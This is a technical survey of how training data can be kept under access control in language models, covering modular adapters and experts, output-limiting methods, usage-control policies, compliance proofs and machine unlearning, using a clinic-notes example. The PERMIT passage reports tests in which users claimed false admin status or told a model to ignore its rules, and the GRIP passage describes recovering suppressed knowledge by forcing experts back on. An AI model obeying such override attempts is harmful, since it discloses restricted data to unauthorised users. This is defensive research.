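
### One adapter for each source

Tiwari and colleagues trained one *adapter* (a small set of extra weights, as in LoRA) for each source instead of a model for every combination of sources. Their sources were 50 Reddit forums and 79 code repositories, which stood in for departments with separate access rules.

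When a user enters text, the software converts the beginning into a list of numbers and compares it with a similar summary of each source the user may access. It runs the adapters for the three closest sources and combines their predictions, giving more weight to the adapters that have predicted the text best so far. Most modular models instead learn to make this selection by training on all the data together, so a forbidden source could affect which adapters the model uses even when that source's own adapter is switched off.

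The researchers tested the forum adapters on GPT-2 with 500 random sets of permissions. When the user could access all 50 forums, perplexity was about 38% lower than for the public model. It was 48% lower for a model trained on everything with no access control. Access to a single forum still lowered perplexity by 11.5% on average. Withholding the forum that the text came from greatly reduced the improvement when the user could access few others. With many others available, it reduced the best improvement by only 8% for forum text and 4% for Python code. The method added at most 1.9% to the response time, but only because three processors ran the three adapters in parallel.

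Some newer designs offer weaker guarantees. *PermDoRA* (2026) merges the adapters a user may access into one. It has no formal guarantee and relies on tests of whether an outsider can detect training records. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) unlocks each adapter with a secret key. This method controls which adapter answers but not what that adapter has learned, so someone who steals the research key can get whatever the clinic adapter reveals.

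### FlexOlmo: experts trained apart

An adapter's small size limits how much it can learn. FlexOlmo instead uses full-size parts. It builds on the *mixture of experts*, a common design in which each layer of a model has several blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Engineers normally train the experts and the router together, so no expert is tied to a single data source.

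In *FLEXOLMO*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) train a separate expert module on each owner's private data. They first train a public model and give every data owner a copy. Each owner duplicates the public expert, freezes the original and all the shared weights, and trains only the duplicate on private data. Because each new expert is trained to work with the same frozen public expert, the new experts also work together later, although none was trained on another owner's data.

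The owner also trains a short list of numbers, rᵢ, that describes what the expert is good at. In the finished model, a list of numbers, x, represents each token, and expert i gets the score rᵢ · x. The layer runs the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. To remove a source, the company deletes its expert and the matching rᵢ, with no further training needed.

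The full model had 37 billion weights and eight experts. One expert was trained on public data, and the other seven were trained on datasets that stood in for private data, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts. Shi and colleagues tested the model on 31 tasks. Scores are in per cent.

| Tests | Public model | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 17.2 |
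| News writing | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Average of all 11 groups of tests | 42.4 | 52.4 |

Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model, but the averages in the table imply about 24%. Much of the gain comes from mathematics and code, which the public model could hardly do. Without those two groups, the average is 56.7, compared with 50.8 for the public model, a gain of about 12%.

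Separating the data moderately reduces performance. A smaller version of FlexOlmo with four data sources averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts reached 51.5 when trained on all the same data at once, using twice the computation, and 46.3 when trained on half the data with equal computation.

The loss from switching off one expert depends on what the others can do. When the researchers removed the news expert, news writing got worse and unrelated tasks barely changed. The possible loss was small, since even the public model alone scored 76.0 in news writing. Removing the mathematics expert would presumably hurt far more, because no other expert scored above 14 in mathematics.

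Shi and colleagues claim that removing an expert completely removes its data. This holds for the basic version, but they also offer an optional step that tunes the whole router after the experts are joined. This step uses only public text, but it favours text that resembles the private sets and runs with every expert switched on. The clinic expert would therefore affect the other experts' router numbers, which would keep a faint trace of the notes after the clinic expert was removed. A company that needs strict non-interference should skip this step, which would reduce performance only a little, to an average of 51.3.

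An expert can still leak its training data when it is switched on. The researchers gave the models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest almost exactly within ten attempts. They recovered 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo, 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on the same set and 0.1% from the public model, which was not trained on it. The researchers advise owners of sensitive data to train their expert with differential privacy. In the running example, this would protect patients from the researchers who are allowed to use the clinic part.

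### FlexMoRE: smaller experts

Each FlexOlmo expert adds over 4 billion weights. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes how this became a problem for Danish Foundation Models, a project that wants hospitals and public bodies to contribute experts without sharing their data. The combined model would soon be too large for its partners' machines.

*FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) shrank six of FlexOlmo's experts into adapters. It subtracted the public expert's weights from each private expert's weights, which leaves what the private data changed, and kept only the strongest patterns in that difference. The number of patterns kept is the adapter's *rank*. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 64 stores about 3% as many numbers as the full table.

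The best version had 10.75 billion weights and averaged 47.18 on general tests, compared with 33.27 billion weights and an average of 45.46 for the version with full-size experts. The experts needed higher ranks for reasoning tests than for knowledge tests. The full-size experts had made the model worse at some general tasks, and discarding most of each expert probably raised the average by undoing part of that damage.

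These results are weaker evidence of how much the adapters keep of the private data. The researchers left out FlexOlmo's tests of news writing, poetry and code. In their best version, the news adapter had rank 1, so it kept almost nothing of what the news expert had learned, but this did not lower the test scores. The public expert scored 47.17 with just the mathematics adapter, practically the same as with all six. A company could therefore switch off the other five with almost no loss in score on these tests, but a hospital would want to know how well the system answers questions about its own patients' diseases.

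### Separating knowledge after training

A company that already has a shared model might hope to move the restricted knowledge into a removable part. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into added experts, which only authorised users get. After removing the experts for the public version, the researchers still applied a light round of unlearning to match the strongest unlearning methods, so some of the knowledge had probably stayed in, or returned to, the shared weights. For clinic notes, this method could reduce what support customers can extract, but it could not establish non-interference.

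Changing the router is not enough either. *GRIP* (2026) found that some unlearning methods for mixtures of experts only steer questions away from the experts that hold the knowledge. Someone with full access to the model can force those experts back on and recover the knowledge. A company that gives its support model to a partner should therefore delete the clinic part from the file rather than just switch it off.

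### Limiting exposure in shared systems

Separate parts of a system learn less because each sees less data. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *DOMBA*, try to avoid this loss by letting restricted data shape answers for everyone while making the system unlikely to reveal secrets. They divide the sources into two halves and train a model on each. For each possible next word, the system combines the two models' probabilities into one that is close to the lower of the two.

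Suppose one model has learned a secret name and gives it a probability of 0.6, while the other gives it 0.001. Averaging the two would give about 0.3, and the name would often appear in the output. The system instead takes the minimum, 0.001, so the name rarely appears. (The actual method first adjusts for how each model spreads its probabilities over all words.) Ordinary language remains likely because both models have learned it. For users with access to a particular source, the system also trains the other model on that source, so that both have learned it.

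Segal and colleagues tested this on recipes and film reviews, treating each dish or film as a separate access level. An attacker tries to distinguish real secrets, such as an actor's name, from false ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Perplexity: recipes | Perplexity: reviews | Attack: recipes | Attack: reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
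| A model per access level | 27.9 | 54.2 | Secure by design | Secure by design |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

DOMBA came close to the unrestricted model in quality and far surpassed the separate models. Each separate model was trained on at most about 2,000 documents, and some on fewer than 200. They also started from a 2018 model with 117 million weights, so a stronger base would probably narrow the gap. The attack scores show that some information still leaks. The method also assumes that no secret appears in both halves. If the patient mentioned her diagnosis in a support call, and the clinic notes and call transcripts were in different halves, both models would have been trained on it and the minimum would not hide it.

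In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model see the restricted text and steer how it uses that text. They found that telling a model about a user's permissions shifts its internal calculations in a small number of consistent directions. Their method learns a correction along those directions for each permission level and applies it while the model writes.

PERMIT was tested on records from a medical management system, using four roles with four permission levels each. Without any rules, two open models disclosed restricted details in about 97% of cases. Stating the rules in the instructions reduced this to 9.0% for one model and 42.2% for the other, while PERMIT reduced it to 0.0% and 2.5%. When users falsely claimed to be administrators or told the first model to ignore its rules, it disclosed restricted details in 1.0% of cases.

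Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and present the method as an addition to access control, which seems right. Like DOMBA, the method can help a company keep the notes from the wrong audience, but the notes still influence what people outside research receive. If the company can keep the clinic part out of support altogether, it has little reason to load that part and then steer the model away from it.

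### When the base changes

Separate parts handle new data well as long as the base model stays fixed. New call transcripts change only the part trained on calls, which keeps the same label after every round of training, so labels no longer spread from one data source to another.

However, the parts fit only the base they were trained with. In FlexMoRE, a private expert is the public expert plus a stored difference. If the company retrains the public expert and adds the old difference, the resulting combination is untrained. It might still work if the public expert changed only slightly, but the company would have to test it. When Shi and colleagues moved to a stronger base, they trained new mathematics and code experts for it. The resulting model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for an ordinary model with the same training budget, but each answer took 2.5 times as much computation.

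Each of their experts was trained on 50 billion tokens, so replacing seven would take 350 billion, over a third of what the original base needed. No company could do that every five hours, so it would have to keep the base unchanged for months and update only the parts. Cursor's engineers, however, describe updating all the weights in every cycle.

Retraining also requires the original data and permission to use it again. This helps the patient who withdrew, because her notes can't lawfully go into the new clinic part. But if the clinic has deleted its notes or ended the contract, the company loses that part. To keep the old parts compatible, the company might be tempted to train the new base with them attached. The clinic part would then influence the base, and through it every support answer.

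Ai2 describes two later projects that differ in how well they keep data separable. BAR extends the separation by training each new skill separately on a shared base, including in the late stages that teach a model to follow instructions. EMO lets experts' specialities form during training. This may produce better experts, but an expert on heart disease could be trained on both clinic notes and support chats, and the company could then no longer remove one source by removing one expert.

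### When answers become training data

The separation also fails if the company trains on saved answers without checking which parts produced them. A research answer may draw on the clinic part. If an engineer adds that answer to the training data for the call part, information from the clinic notes can reach support customers, even though nobody loaded the clinic part for support.

The company can prevent this by recording which parts were on for each answer and combining their labels. An answer from the base, the chat part and the clinic part gets the label {research}, so the company may use it to train only the clinic part. A support answer from the base, the chat part and the call part gets {support}, so it may train only the call part. A user's reaction to an answer needs the same label as the answer, because rewarding the model for an answer teaches it to repeat that answer.

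Segal and colleagues suggest training a single student model on DOMBA's outputs to avoid running two models. They didn't test this. A student would need less compute to run, but it would put all the sources back into one set of weights, so the company could no longer remove a single source. The experiments on soft labels also suggest that a student can learn things that no single answer contains.

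### Millions of separate consents

Giving every person a separate part would not work. Tiwari and colleagues say that an adapter per user would be prohibitively expensive for millions of users, and suggest differential privacy instead. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar objection to adapters for each role in an organisation. If each patient had an adapter, it would learn from only a handful of notes, and the system could run only a few adapters for any answer. These limits may be more serious than storage. At FlexMoRE's smallest size, about 1.5 million numbers per adapter, adapters for a million patients would take 1.5 trillion numbers, which a large company could store.

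If people differ only in the purposes they allow, the company can group them by their choices. Three purposes have seven combinations that allow at least one use, so seven parts are enough for any number of people. Ten purposes would need up to 1,023 parts, many of them with little data. Grouping works less well for documents inside a company, because lists of permitted readers vary much more than lists of purposes.

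If a patient withdraws consent, the company has to retrain the whole clinic part from the base without her notes, because they are mixed with other people's. This takes much less computation than retraining the whole model, and sharded retraining, a form of machine unlearning, reduces the computation further by using smaller pieces. But if 1,000 of a million patients withdraw each year, the company would get almost three withdrawals a day and would probably handle them in batches.

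Retrieval can handle individual choices at this scale because each document in the store can have its own terms. The company could therefore use both designs for research. It would train the clinic part with differential privacy, so that this part learns what many patients have in common, and let researchers retrieve individual notes from a store. When a patient withdraws, the company removes her notes from the store the same day, and her influence on the clinic part stays within a known limit until the next retraining removes it.

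## Usage control: duties that continue after access

*Usage control* is a security method that adds duties, such as deleting a file or sending a notice, to access control and keeps checking the rules while somebody uses the data. These duties can continue long after access. For example, a company that promises to remove a patient's notes on the day she withdraws may have to do so years after it received them. A label that lists permitted purposes doesn't impose such duties.

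Ordinary access control checks permission only once, just before use, as *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) explains. If an employee opens a file at nine and loses her permission at ten, she may still be reading it at noon. Under usage control, the system would close the file at ten.

### The UCON model

The best-known model of usage control is UCON, from Park and Sandhu's *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004). It combines access control with digital rights management, the technology that publishers use to limit what buyers do with e-books and music. In UCON, a *subject* (a person or organisation) asks to exercise a right on an *object*, such as a file. The decision depends on three factors:

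- *Authorisations* compare attributes of the subject and the object, such as a doctor's speciality and the type of record.
- *Obligations* are actions that somebody must perform before or during the use. For example, a patient must agree to a consent form before a doctor may operate.
- *Conditions* concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or the location of the computer.

The system can check each factor before the use begins, while it continues, or both. For authorisations, Park and Sandhu write the two checks like this:

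allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Subject s may exercise right r on object o only if their attributes, ATT(s) and ATT(o), pass the test preA. Passing preA does not guarantee access, so a policy can add further requirements. If the attributes later fail the ongoing test onA, the system ends the use.

Attributes can also change as a result of use. Suppose at most ten people may use a file at once. When an eleventh person opens it, the count rises to 11 and the system cuts off whoever started earliest. A company could also count the training rounds that include a patient's notes, and stop using the notes once the privacy loss from those rounds reaches the total ε it promised her under differential privacy.

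UCON is worse at handling duties that fall due after use ends. Park and Sandhu call these global obligations and leave them out of the core model, which decides one request at a time. Later researchers have included them. *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (Akaichi and Kirrane, 2022) gives the example of a marketing company that may download people's data but must delete it within ten days.

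According to *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025), UCON still has no standard specification or widely adopted implementation. Part of the reason, as *Specifying a Usage Control System* explains, is that ongoing checks, obligations and simultaneous requests make it hard to define exactly what a correct system should do.

Schütte and Brost (2018) point out in *LUCON* that usage control mostly decides on requests for a resource and doesn't follow how data is processed and combined. Label systems are better at this tracking. LUCON, built for messages between industrial machines, attaches labels to each message and lets a policy block the message or require an action. A training loop needs both usage control and labels, because the company has to know where the clinic notes went before it can carry out any duty concerning them.

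### Duties on somebody else's computer

The clinic's control over its notes becomes much weaker when it sends them to the company. A *sticky policy* is a set of machine-readable terms that travels with the data. Pearson and Casassa Mont, in *Sticky Policies*, describe a way to bind the two together with encryption, which would work as follows for the clinic:

1. The clinic encrypts the notes with a secret key.
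2. It computes a short fingerprint of the policy, which changes if anyone edits the policy. It seals the key and the fingerprint together so that only an independent *trust authority* can open them.
3. The company receives the encrypted notes, the policy and the sealed key, and asks the authority to release the key.
4. The authority checks whether the company meets the terms. It may ask for a signed promise or inspect the company's systems, and it logs the result.
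5. If the check succeeds, the authority releases the key to the company.

In Pearson and Casassa Mont's example, a patient wants her record to go only to research teams. She also wants them to delete it after three years and to tell her every time someone passes it on.

The encryption enforces only the terms for access. Once the company has the key, it can copy the readable text into a training file with no policy attached, and the duty to delete is then only a promise recorded in the authority's log. Hilty, Basin and Pretschner note in *On Obligations* that nobody can guarantee, when access is granted, that such commitments will be kept. If a rule forbids passing data on, the provider may not even be able to observe a breach.

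*Distributed usage control* tries to enforce duties on the recipient's machine. *Mechanisms for Usage Control*, by Pretschner, Hilty and colleagues, models several mechanisms for this. Hilty and colleagues (2007) distinguish two strategies. A control mechanism on the recipient's side makes a violation impossible, as when an e-book reader blocks printing. An observation mechanism sends the provider a report of what happens, and the provider can penalize violations. For the clinic notes, the company could install training software that will not load withdrawn notes, or send the clinic a log of every file each training job loads.

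### A policy for the clinic notes

Suppose the clinic in the running example sets these terms:

1. The company may use the notes only for research.
2. It may not use a patient's notes after she withdraws her consent.
3. Before each round that trains on her notes, it must notify her.
4. It must delete every copy of her notes within 30 days of her withdrawal.

In UCON's style, the policy looks like this:

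allowed(job, note, train) ⇒ purpose(job) = research ∧ withdrawn(note) = no ∧ notified(note) = yes

stopped(job, note, train) ⇐ withdrawn(note) = yes

IF withdrawn(note) becomes yes at time τ THEN delete(all copies of note) by τ + 30 days

The attribute "notified" returns to "no" after every round, so that one notice cannot cover two rounds. The last line is a global obligation.

A policy can realistically treat training as an action that needs permission. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) includes a sample policy that forbids training a model on certain data. Another lets a company send data to a language model only if software first redacts the data, replaces customer numbers with codes and records the event.

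The company can check different clauses at different points in the loop:

| Clause | Before a round | During a round | After a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | Compare the job's declared purpose with the policy | Block changes to the declared purpose | Check each use of the checkpoint, if the clause covers it |
| No use after withdrawal | Remove withdrawn notes | Stop loading newly withdrawn notes | Keep them out of replay |
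| Notice | Confirm that notices went out | Nothing to check | Too late |
| Deletion within 30 days | List existing copies | Record each new copy | Confirm that the listed copies are gone |

The checks before a round are the most reliable, because the notes are still files with known attributes. But the software can read only the declared purpose, so a person still has to judge whether a job really is for research. *Policy-Driven AI in Dataspaces* (2025) warns that a mismatch between legal rules and their machine-readable versions can lead to compliance problems or useless policies.

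The notice clause is easy to check but would soon produce far too many notices. If the company replays the notes in every five-hour round, each patient gets 1,752 a year. A monthly notice listing the planned rounds would serve patients better, but the clinic would have to write that into the policy.

Withdrawal during a round is harder to handle, because UCON can stop the job from reading more of the patient's notes, but the batches already processed have changed the weights. The company can finish the round and accept a partial trace of the notes, or discard the round and restart from the previous checkpoint. If every round includes notes from a million patients and 1,000 of them withdraw each year at random times, more than 40% of rounds would include a withdrawal, too many for the company to restart each time. Applying withdrawals at the start of the next round would be more practical,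 if the policy allows a delay of up to five hours.

The deletion clause is the hardest to check. The company can confirm that the copies on its list are gone, but the list won't include a file that an engineer saved elsewhere without recording it. The clinic and the company may also disagree about whether checkpoint 3 counts as a copy.

### Which duties pass to the model

Training creates a new object, which UCON can treat in two ways. One is as a *derivative object*, which is created when somebody uses the original, such as the log that a music player creates when a customer plays a song. Park and Sandhu argue that such objects need their own controls, with the roles reversed. The listener is now the provider of the log, and she should be able to review what it will contain, refuse its creation, block parts such as her identity and monitor its use. A programmer is in much the same position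 when Cursor trains its next checkpoint on an edit she undid, and Privacy Mode roughly gives her the right to refuse.

UCON treats an object that *includes* other objects differently, letting the providers of the included objects limit what anyone may do with the whole. A checkpoint is a derivative object, since the company used the notes to create it. Whether it also includes the notes is the same dispute about memorised content, and UCON has no rule for settling it, so somebody has to decide which duties the checkpoint inherits.

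Under the strictest rule, merged data inherits the usage policies of all its sources. Su and Biennier (2012), in *Originator usage control with business process slicing*, apply this rule to companies that merge data in a supply chain, but only where the sources can no longer be told apart. If a file lists each supplier's stock figures separately, a reader must follow only the policy for the entry she reads, but once the figures are combined into a single production schedule, she must satisfy every supplier's policy.

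Weights are like the schedule, so under this rule the company would have to delete checkpoint 3, and every checkpoint trained from it, within 30 days of the first withdrawal. If 10 of 10,000 patients withdrew each year, there would be a withdrawal about every five weeks.

Inheriting every duty can also make compliance impossible. Combined limits on use may leave no permitted use, but the company can still comply by not using the model. Duties, however, can contradict each other. If the clinic requires deletion within 30 days and the supplier of the call transcripts requires the company to keep every model for two years so auditors can examine it, the company cannot satisfy both. Su and Biennier's method checks for conflicts when policies merge, but somebody still has to resolve them.

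A milder rule passes only the limits on use to the checkpoint, much as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose for purposes. The research clause would apply to the checkpoint, while the duties to notify and delete would apply only to the notes. The withdrawal clause is awkward because it is also a limit on use. If it passes to the checkpoint, a single withdrawal would ban all use of the model, which is hardly better than deleting it. Otherwise, the company may go on using a model that can reproduce the patient's notes.

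The company could instead apply the duties only to checkpoints from which somebody could extract the notes. This fits the EDPB's test for anonymity and exempts models that contain nothing recognisable. But further training can make content extractable again, so the duties could lapse at one checkpoint and apply again at the next.

The most promising approach is to write the inheritance rule into the policy. A LUCON policy specifies how labels change when a service processes or merges messages. A clinic could do the same for training. The research limit would pass to the model unchanged. The duty to delete would become a duty to retire, by a fixed date, any checkpoint trained on withdrawn notes. The duty to notify would apply to each release instead of each round. Su and Biennier add a tag that specifies whom a requirement binds, such as only the direct partner or everyone until the transaction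 ends. With such a tag, the clinic could decide whether its terms also bind a partner that later receives the model.

Some duties make sense for a model only in a different form, and this approach allows for that. However, the clinic has to anticipate what the company will do, and a small clinic may have to accept whatever rule the company offers.

### Proofs of compliance

In the arrangements so far, the clinic mostly has to trust the company's account of what it did. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) replaces part of that account with mathematical proof. It uses *federated learning*, in which several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them.

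In PoCoFL, each hospital first publishes a *commitment*, a value that fixes its data without revealing it. It then attaches a *zero-knowledge proof* to its contribution. Such a proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A policy φ is written as a test, Pred, that returns 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise. If x is the public information and w the private data, the hospital proves that:

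∃w : Pred_φ(x, w) = 1

The server accepts only contributions with a valid proof. It then proves that it included each recorded contribution exactly once, with the agreed weight. An auditor can repeat all these checks later without seeing any patient's record.

One version, for continual learning, has a policy that limits how much a contribution may worsen the model's performance on earlier tasks. George and colleagues tested the policy with 100 simulated clients and four variants of a simple handwritten-digit recognition task. In two rounds, a fifth of the clients submitted a useless model that always answered "0". After the second task, the model had lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on earlier work without the policy and almost none with it. After the fourth, it had lost 3.5 points without the policy and 2.5 with it. The policy also reduced accuracy on the newest task from 28.5%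 to 21.4%.

Those runs applied the policy without generating proofs. George and colleagues measured the cost of the proofs separately, with five clients on a server with 32 virtual processors:

| Cost | Ordinary federated learning | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a client's proof | 80 seconds | 542 seconds |
| Checking a client's proof | 0.9 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Producing the server's proof | 121 seconds | 569 seconds |
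| Checking the server's proof | 1.4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Size of a client's proof | 43 KB | 2.2 MB |

Nine minutes per proof would fit easily into a five-hour round, and the work falls to the party that has to demonstrate compliance. But each client's proof covered only four small images. Clinic notes and a language model with billions of weights would require vastly larger proofs, and these results give no reason to think those are practical yet.

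The framework could probably express the withdrawal clause as a proof that no record in the committed data is on a list of withdrawn patients. But the proofs cover only the conditions that a policy selects, not the whole training run, so a hospital might also train on withdrawn notes and then commit to a file that excludes them. George and colleagues also point out that a proof doesn't show that the committed data is genuine and cannot by itself make a deployment lawful. A policy against forgetting may even work against a patient who withdraws, by rejecting an update that would have weakened the trace of her notes.

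### Data that only one model can read

In *Catch-Only-One*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) build the restriction into the data. They alter each input so that only one authorised model can still use it, and call the altered inputs *non-transferable examples*.

The method uses changes to the input that have little or no effect on the output of a model's first layer. Suppose the first step of model A adds two numbers. Raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 leaves the sum unchanged. If model B instead subtracts the second number from the first, the same change shifts its result by 10. In a real network, W is the table of weights in the first layer and x is the input. Wang and colleagues choose a random change δ for which Wδ is close to zero, and release x + δ. Another model has a different table, W′, so W′δ is usually large.

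On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the authorised model ResNet-50 scored 80.2% on the altered images and 80.3% on the originals. Four other models scored 0.1% or less on the altered images. When attackers retrained their models on altered images with the correct labels, the models scored between 10% and 11% in a test with ten classes, about what guessing would achieve. The method worked less well when the authorised model was SwinV2. SwinV2's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 71.7%, and one unauthorised model still reached 12.9%.

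This would let the clinic control which model can read the notes, but not for what purpose. If research and support share the authorised model, it can read the notes for both. The clinic also couldn't revoke access to notes it had already released, because the authorised model could still read them after a withdrawal.

Repeated training could also make the alteration less effective. The alteration is matched to one model's first layer, and making it requires access to that model's weights. An update that changes all the weights, as Cursor's does, could gradually spoil this match. The company could freeze the first layer, or the clinic could alter the original notes again for each new version. Wang and colleagues warn that data sent to the wrong model can cause silent failures, which would be dangerous if doctors relied on the answers. Their method is designed for inputs to a finished model,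 so it suits a scan sent for analysis better than a set of notes sent for training.

### Who controls the monitor

Usage control depends on a *reference monitor*, a program through which every use of the data must pass. *Towards Usage Control Models* (Park and Sandhu, 2002) requires the monitor to run all the time and to resist tampering. But the company training the model usually runs the monitor too, and its engineers can change it.

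In their 2004 paper, Park and Sandhu expect one of three parties to control the system: the user of the data, its provider or the person it describes. This makes it hard to guarantee proper controls for the other two. They conclude that a sound system needs either a voluntary commitment or legal enforcement. One of their examples is PCASSO, a medical records system in which a patient could see who had accessed her record but had no say in how anyone used it.

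Secure hardware is one way to enforce duties that continue after access. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor that shields a program and its data from the computer's owner, and it can often prove to outsiders which program is running. *Developing an Operational Model for an Internet of Data Based Trusted Data* (2026) describes a data-sharing system for vocational education that runs computations in such an environment or through federated learning and gives recipients only the results. Tamper-proof logs record who did what and whether the policy check succeeded, and data providers can inspect them at any time.

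When the computation is training, however, the result is a checkpoint that may contain memorised notes, so the protection works only if the checkpoint also stays inside the environment and only its answers leave. The environment could then block support questions and shut the checkpoint down on the date the policy sets. This would enforce duties on the model itself, though the clinic would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the program.

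Neither hardware nor proofs can establish that no copy exists elsewhere, so the clinic has to rely on contracts, audits and penalties, whose effect depends on the chance of getting caught. If a hidden copy of the notes is worth €1 million to the company and an audit has a one in ten chance of finding it, the penalty must exceed €10 million to make hiding it unprofitable. An auditor who could query only the model would be much less likely to find a single patient's notes, so the contract should also give the auditor access to storage systems, training logs and staff.

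## Machine unlearning and its limits under repeated training

An auditor can check a company's storage to confirm that it has deleted a patient's notes, but the model trained on them remains. *Machine unlearning* methods try to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. They could let the company in the running example honour a withdrawal of consent without discarding checkpoint 4. Researchers have worked on unlearning for about a decade, mostly with models trained once, and repeated training makes it much harder.

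### Exact and approximate unlearning

The yardstick for unlearning is a model trained again from scratch without the data. Let A be the training procedure, D the dataset and x the patient's record. Let R be an unlearning procedure that takes the trained model and repairs it. Unlearning is *exact* if these two have the same probability distribution:

R(D, A(D), x) and A(D without x)

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. For instance, the order of the records differs from run to run, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that different weights don't show that two models learned from different data. Nobody can confirm exact unlearning by inspecting the weights, so the proof has to come from the procedure.

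*Approximate* unlearning allows a small difference. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, use a definition that comes, in simplified form, to this inequality for every set of models E:

Pr[R(D, A(D), x) ∈ E] ≤ e^α · Pr[A(D without x) ∈ E] + β

With α = 0.1 and β = 0, a result that would occur in 10% of retrained models can occur in at most about 11% of repaired ones. The formula resembles the one for differential privacy, but it limits how much of a record's influence remains after the repair.

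Language model researchers often use "approximate" more loosely. Many of their methods have no such bound, and they judge a method successful if the model answers test questions much as a retrained model would.

### Removing influence and suppressing outputs

A model can pass a test of its answers while the data it was meant to unlearn still influences its weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, therefore distinguish *removal* of data's influence on the weights, such as by retraining without the data, from *suppression* of content in the outputs, such as by filtering answers or training the model to refuse certain questions. Most "unlearning" methods for generative AI only suppress content, and Bogen and colleagues think these methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning. They also avoid the term "exact unlearning" because it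 could suggest that a method can remove anything perfectly. Even retraining removes only the records that somebody has found in the training data.

They identify five mismatches between what policymakers hope for from unlearning and what the methods do:

| Mismatch | How it could arise in the running example |
|---|---|
| Suppression does not replace removal | A filter hides the patient's diagnosis, but her notes still shape the weights |
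| Removal does not guarantee suppression | The company retrains without her notes, but her sister's notes mention the diagnosis |
| A model is not the same as its outputs | A user types in her age and symptoms, and the retrained model infers the diagnosis from similar patients |
| A model is not the same as the use of its outputs | A researcher passes a harmless-looking answer to an advertiser |
| Unlearning can have unintended effects | Removing her notes makes answers about other patients worse |

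CommonCanvas, an image generator, illustrates the second mismatch. All its training images have Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some of those images are photographs of him that people took and licensed themselves.

The reason for the request determines which mismatch matters most. Bogen and colleagues suggest that if the problem is a lack of consent to training, suppressing outputs may be irrelevant, and inferences from other people's properly obtained data may be acceptable. A patient who fears exposure cares more about what the model outputs, and retraining alone may not help her. Someone must also decide which records are hers. For photographs, Bogen and colleagues ask whether a deletion request should cover family pictures, or pictures with the person in the background. The same question applies to the sister's notes.

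### Retraining one shard at a time

Retraining a large model from scratch after every withdrawal would cost far too much. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. The company divides the training data into shards, with each record in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice.
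4. To answer a question, it runs all the models and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote.
5. When somebody withdraws, it goes back to the weights saved before her slice and retrains only that shard's model.

With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires retraining on at most a twentieth of the data, but the saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Each shard has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of being unaffected by 20 random deletions, so those deletions affect about 13 shards on average. Sixty deletions affect about 19, which is consistent with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three times as many requests as shards.

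In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA processed 8 deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a dataset of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image test, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, presumably because each model was trained on too little data. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the drop to about 2 points.

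A company has to choose SISA before it trains a model. Bogen and colleagues note that such methods can't be added to a model that was not built for them. Running 20 models for every answer would also be expensive if each were a large language model.

The arithmetic above assumes that people withdraw at random, but they often share reasons for withdrawing. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, imagine a guild of romance authors whose members vote to withdraw all their books together. They prove, in a simple setting, that people who know what others contributed can damage a model more than people who decide alone, and that people who see each updated model can do more damage than those who see only the first. In their image experiments, requests aimed at the most valuable records did clearly more damage than random ones. Tests commonly use random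 deletions, so they may underestimate how much unlearning will damage a model.

### The cost of going back

SISA's saved slices work like the checkpoints in the running example. To remove the patient's notes after round 4, the company returns to the weights after round 2, w₂, and redoes both later rounds:

repaired weights = U(U(w₂, D₃ without her notes), D₄)

This is exact unlearning if nothing in w₂ or D₄ came from the patient. Redoing two rounds is manageable, but a company that completes a round every five hours would have to redo 144 if a patient withdrew 30 days after her notes entered training.

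The live model also keeps training while the company redoes the earlier rounds. Redoing a round can be quicker because there is no need to wait for users. If it takes one hour, the 144 rounds take 144 hours, during which the live model completes almost 29 more, so catching up fully takes seven and a half days. At two and a half hours per round, it takes 30 days. At five hours, the company never catches up unless it adds computers.

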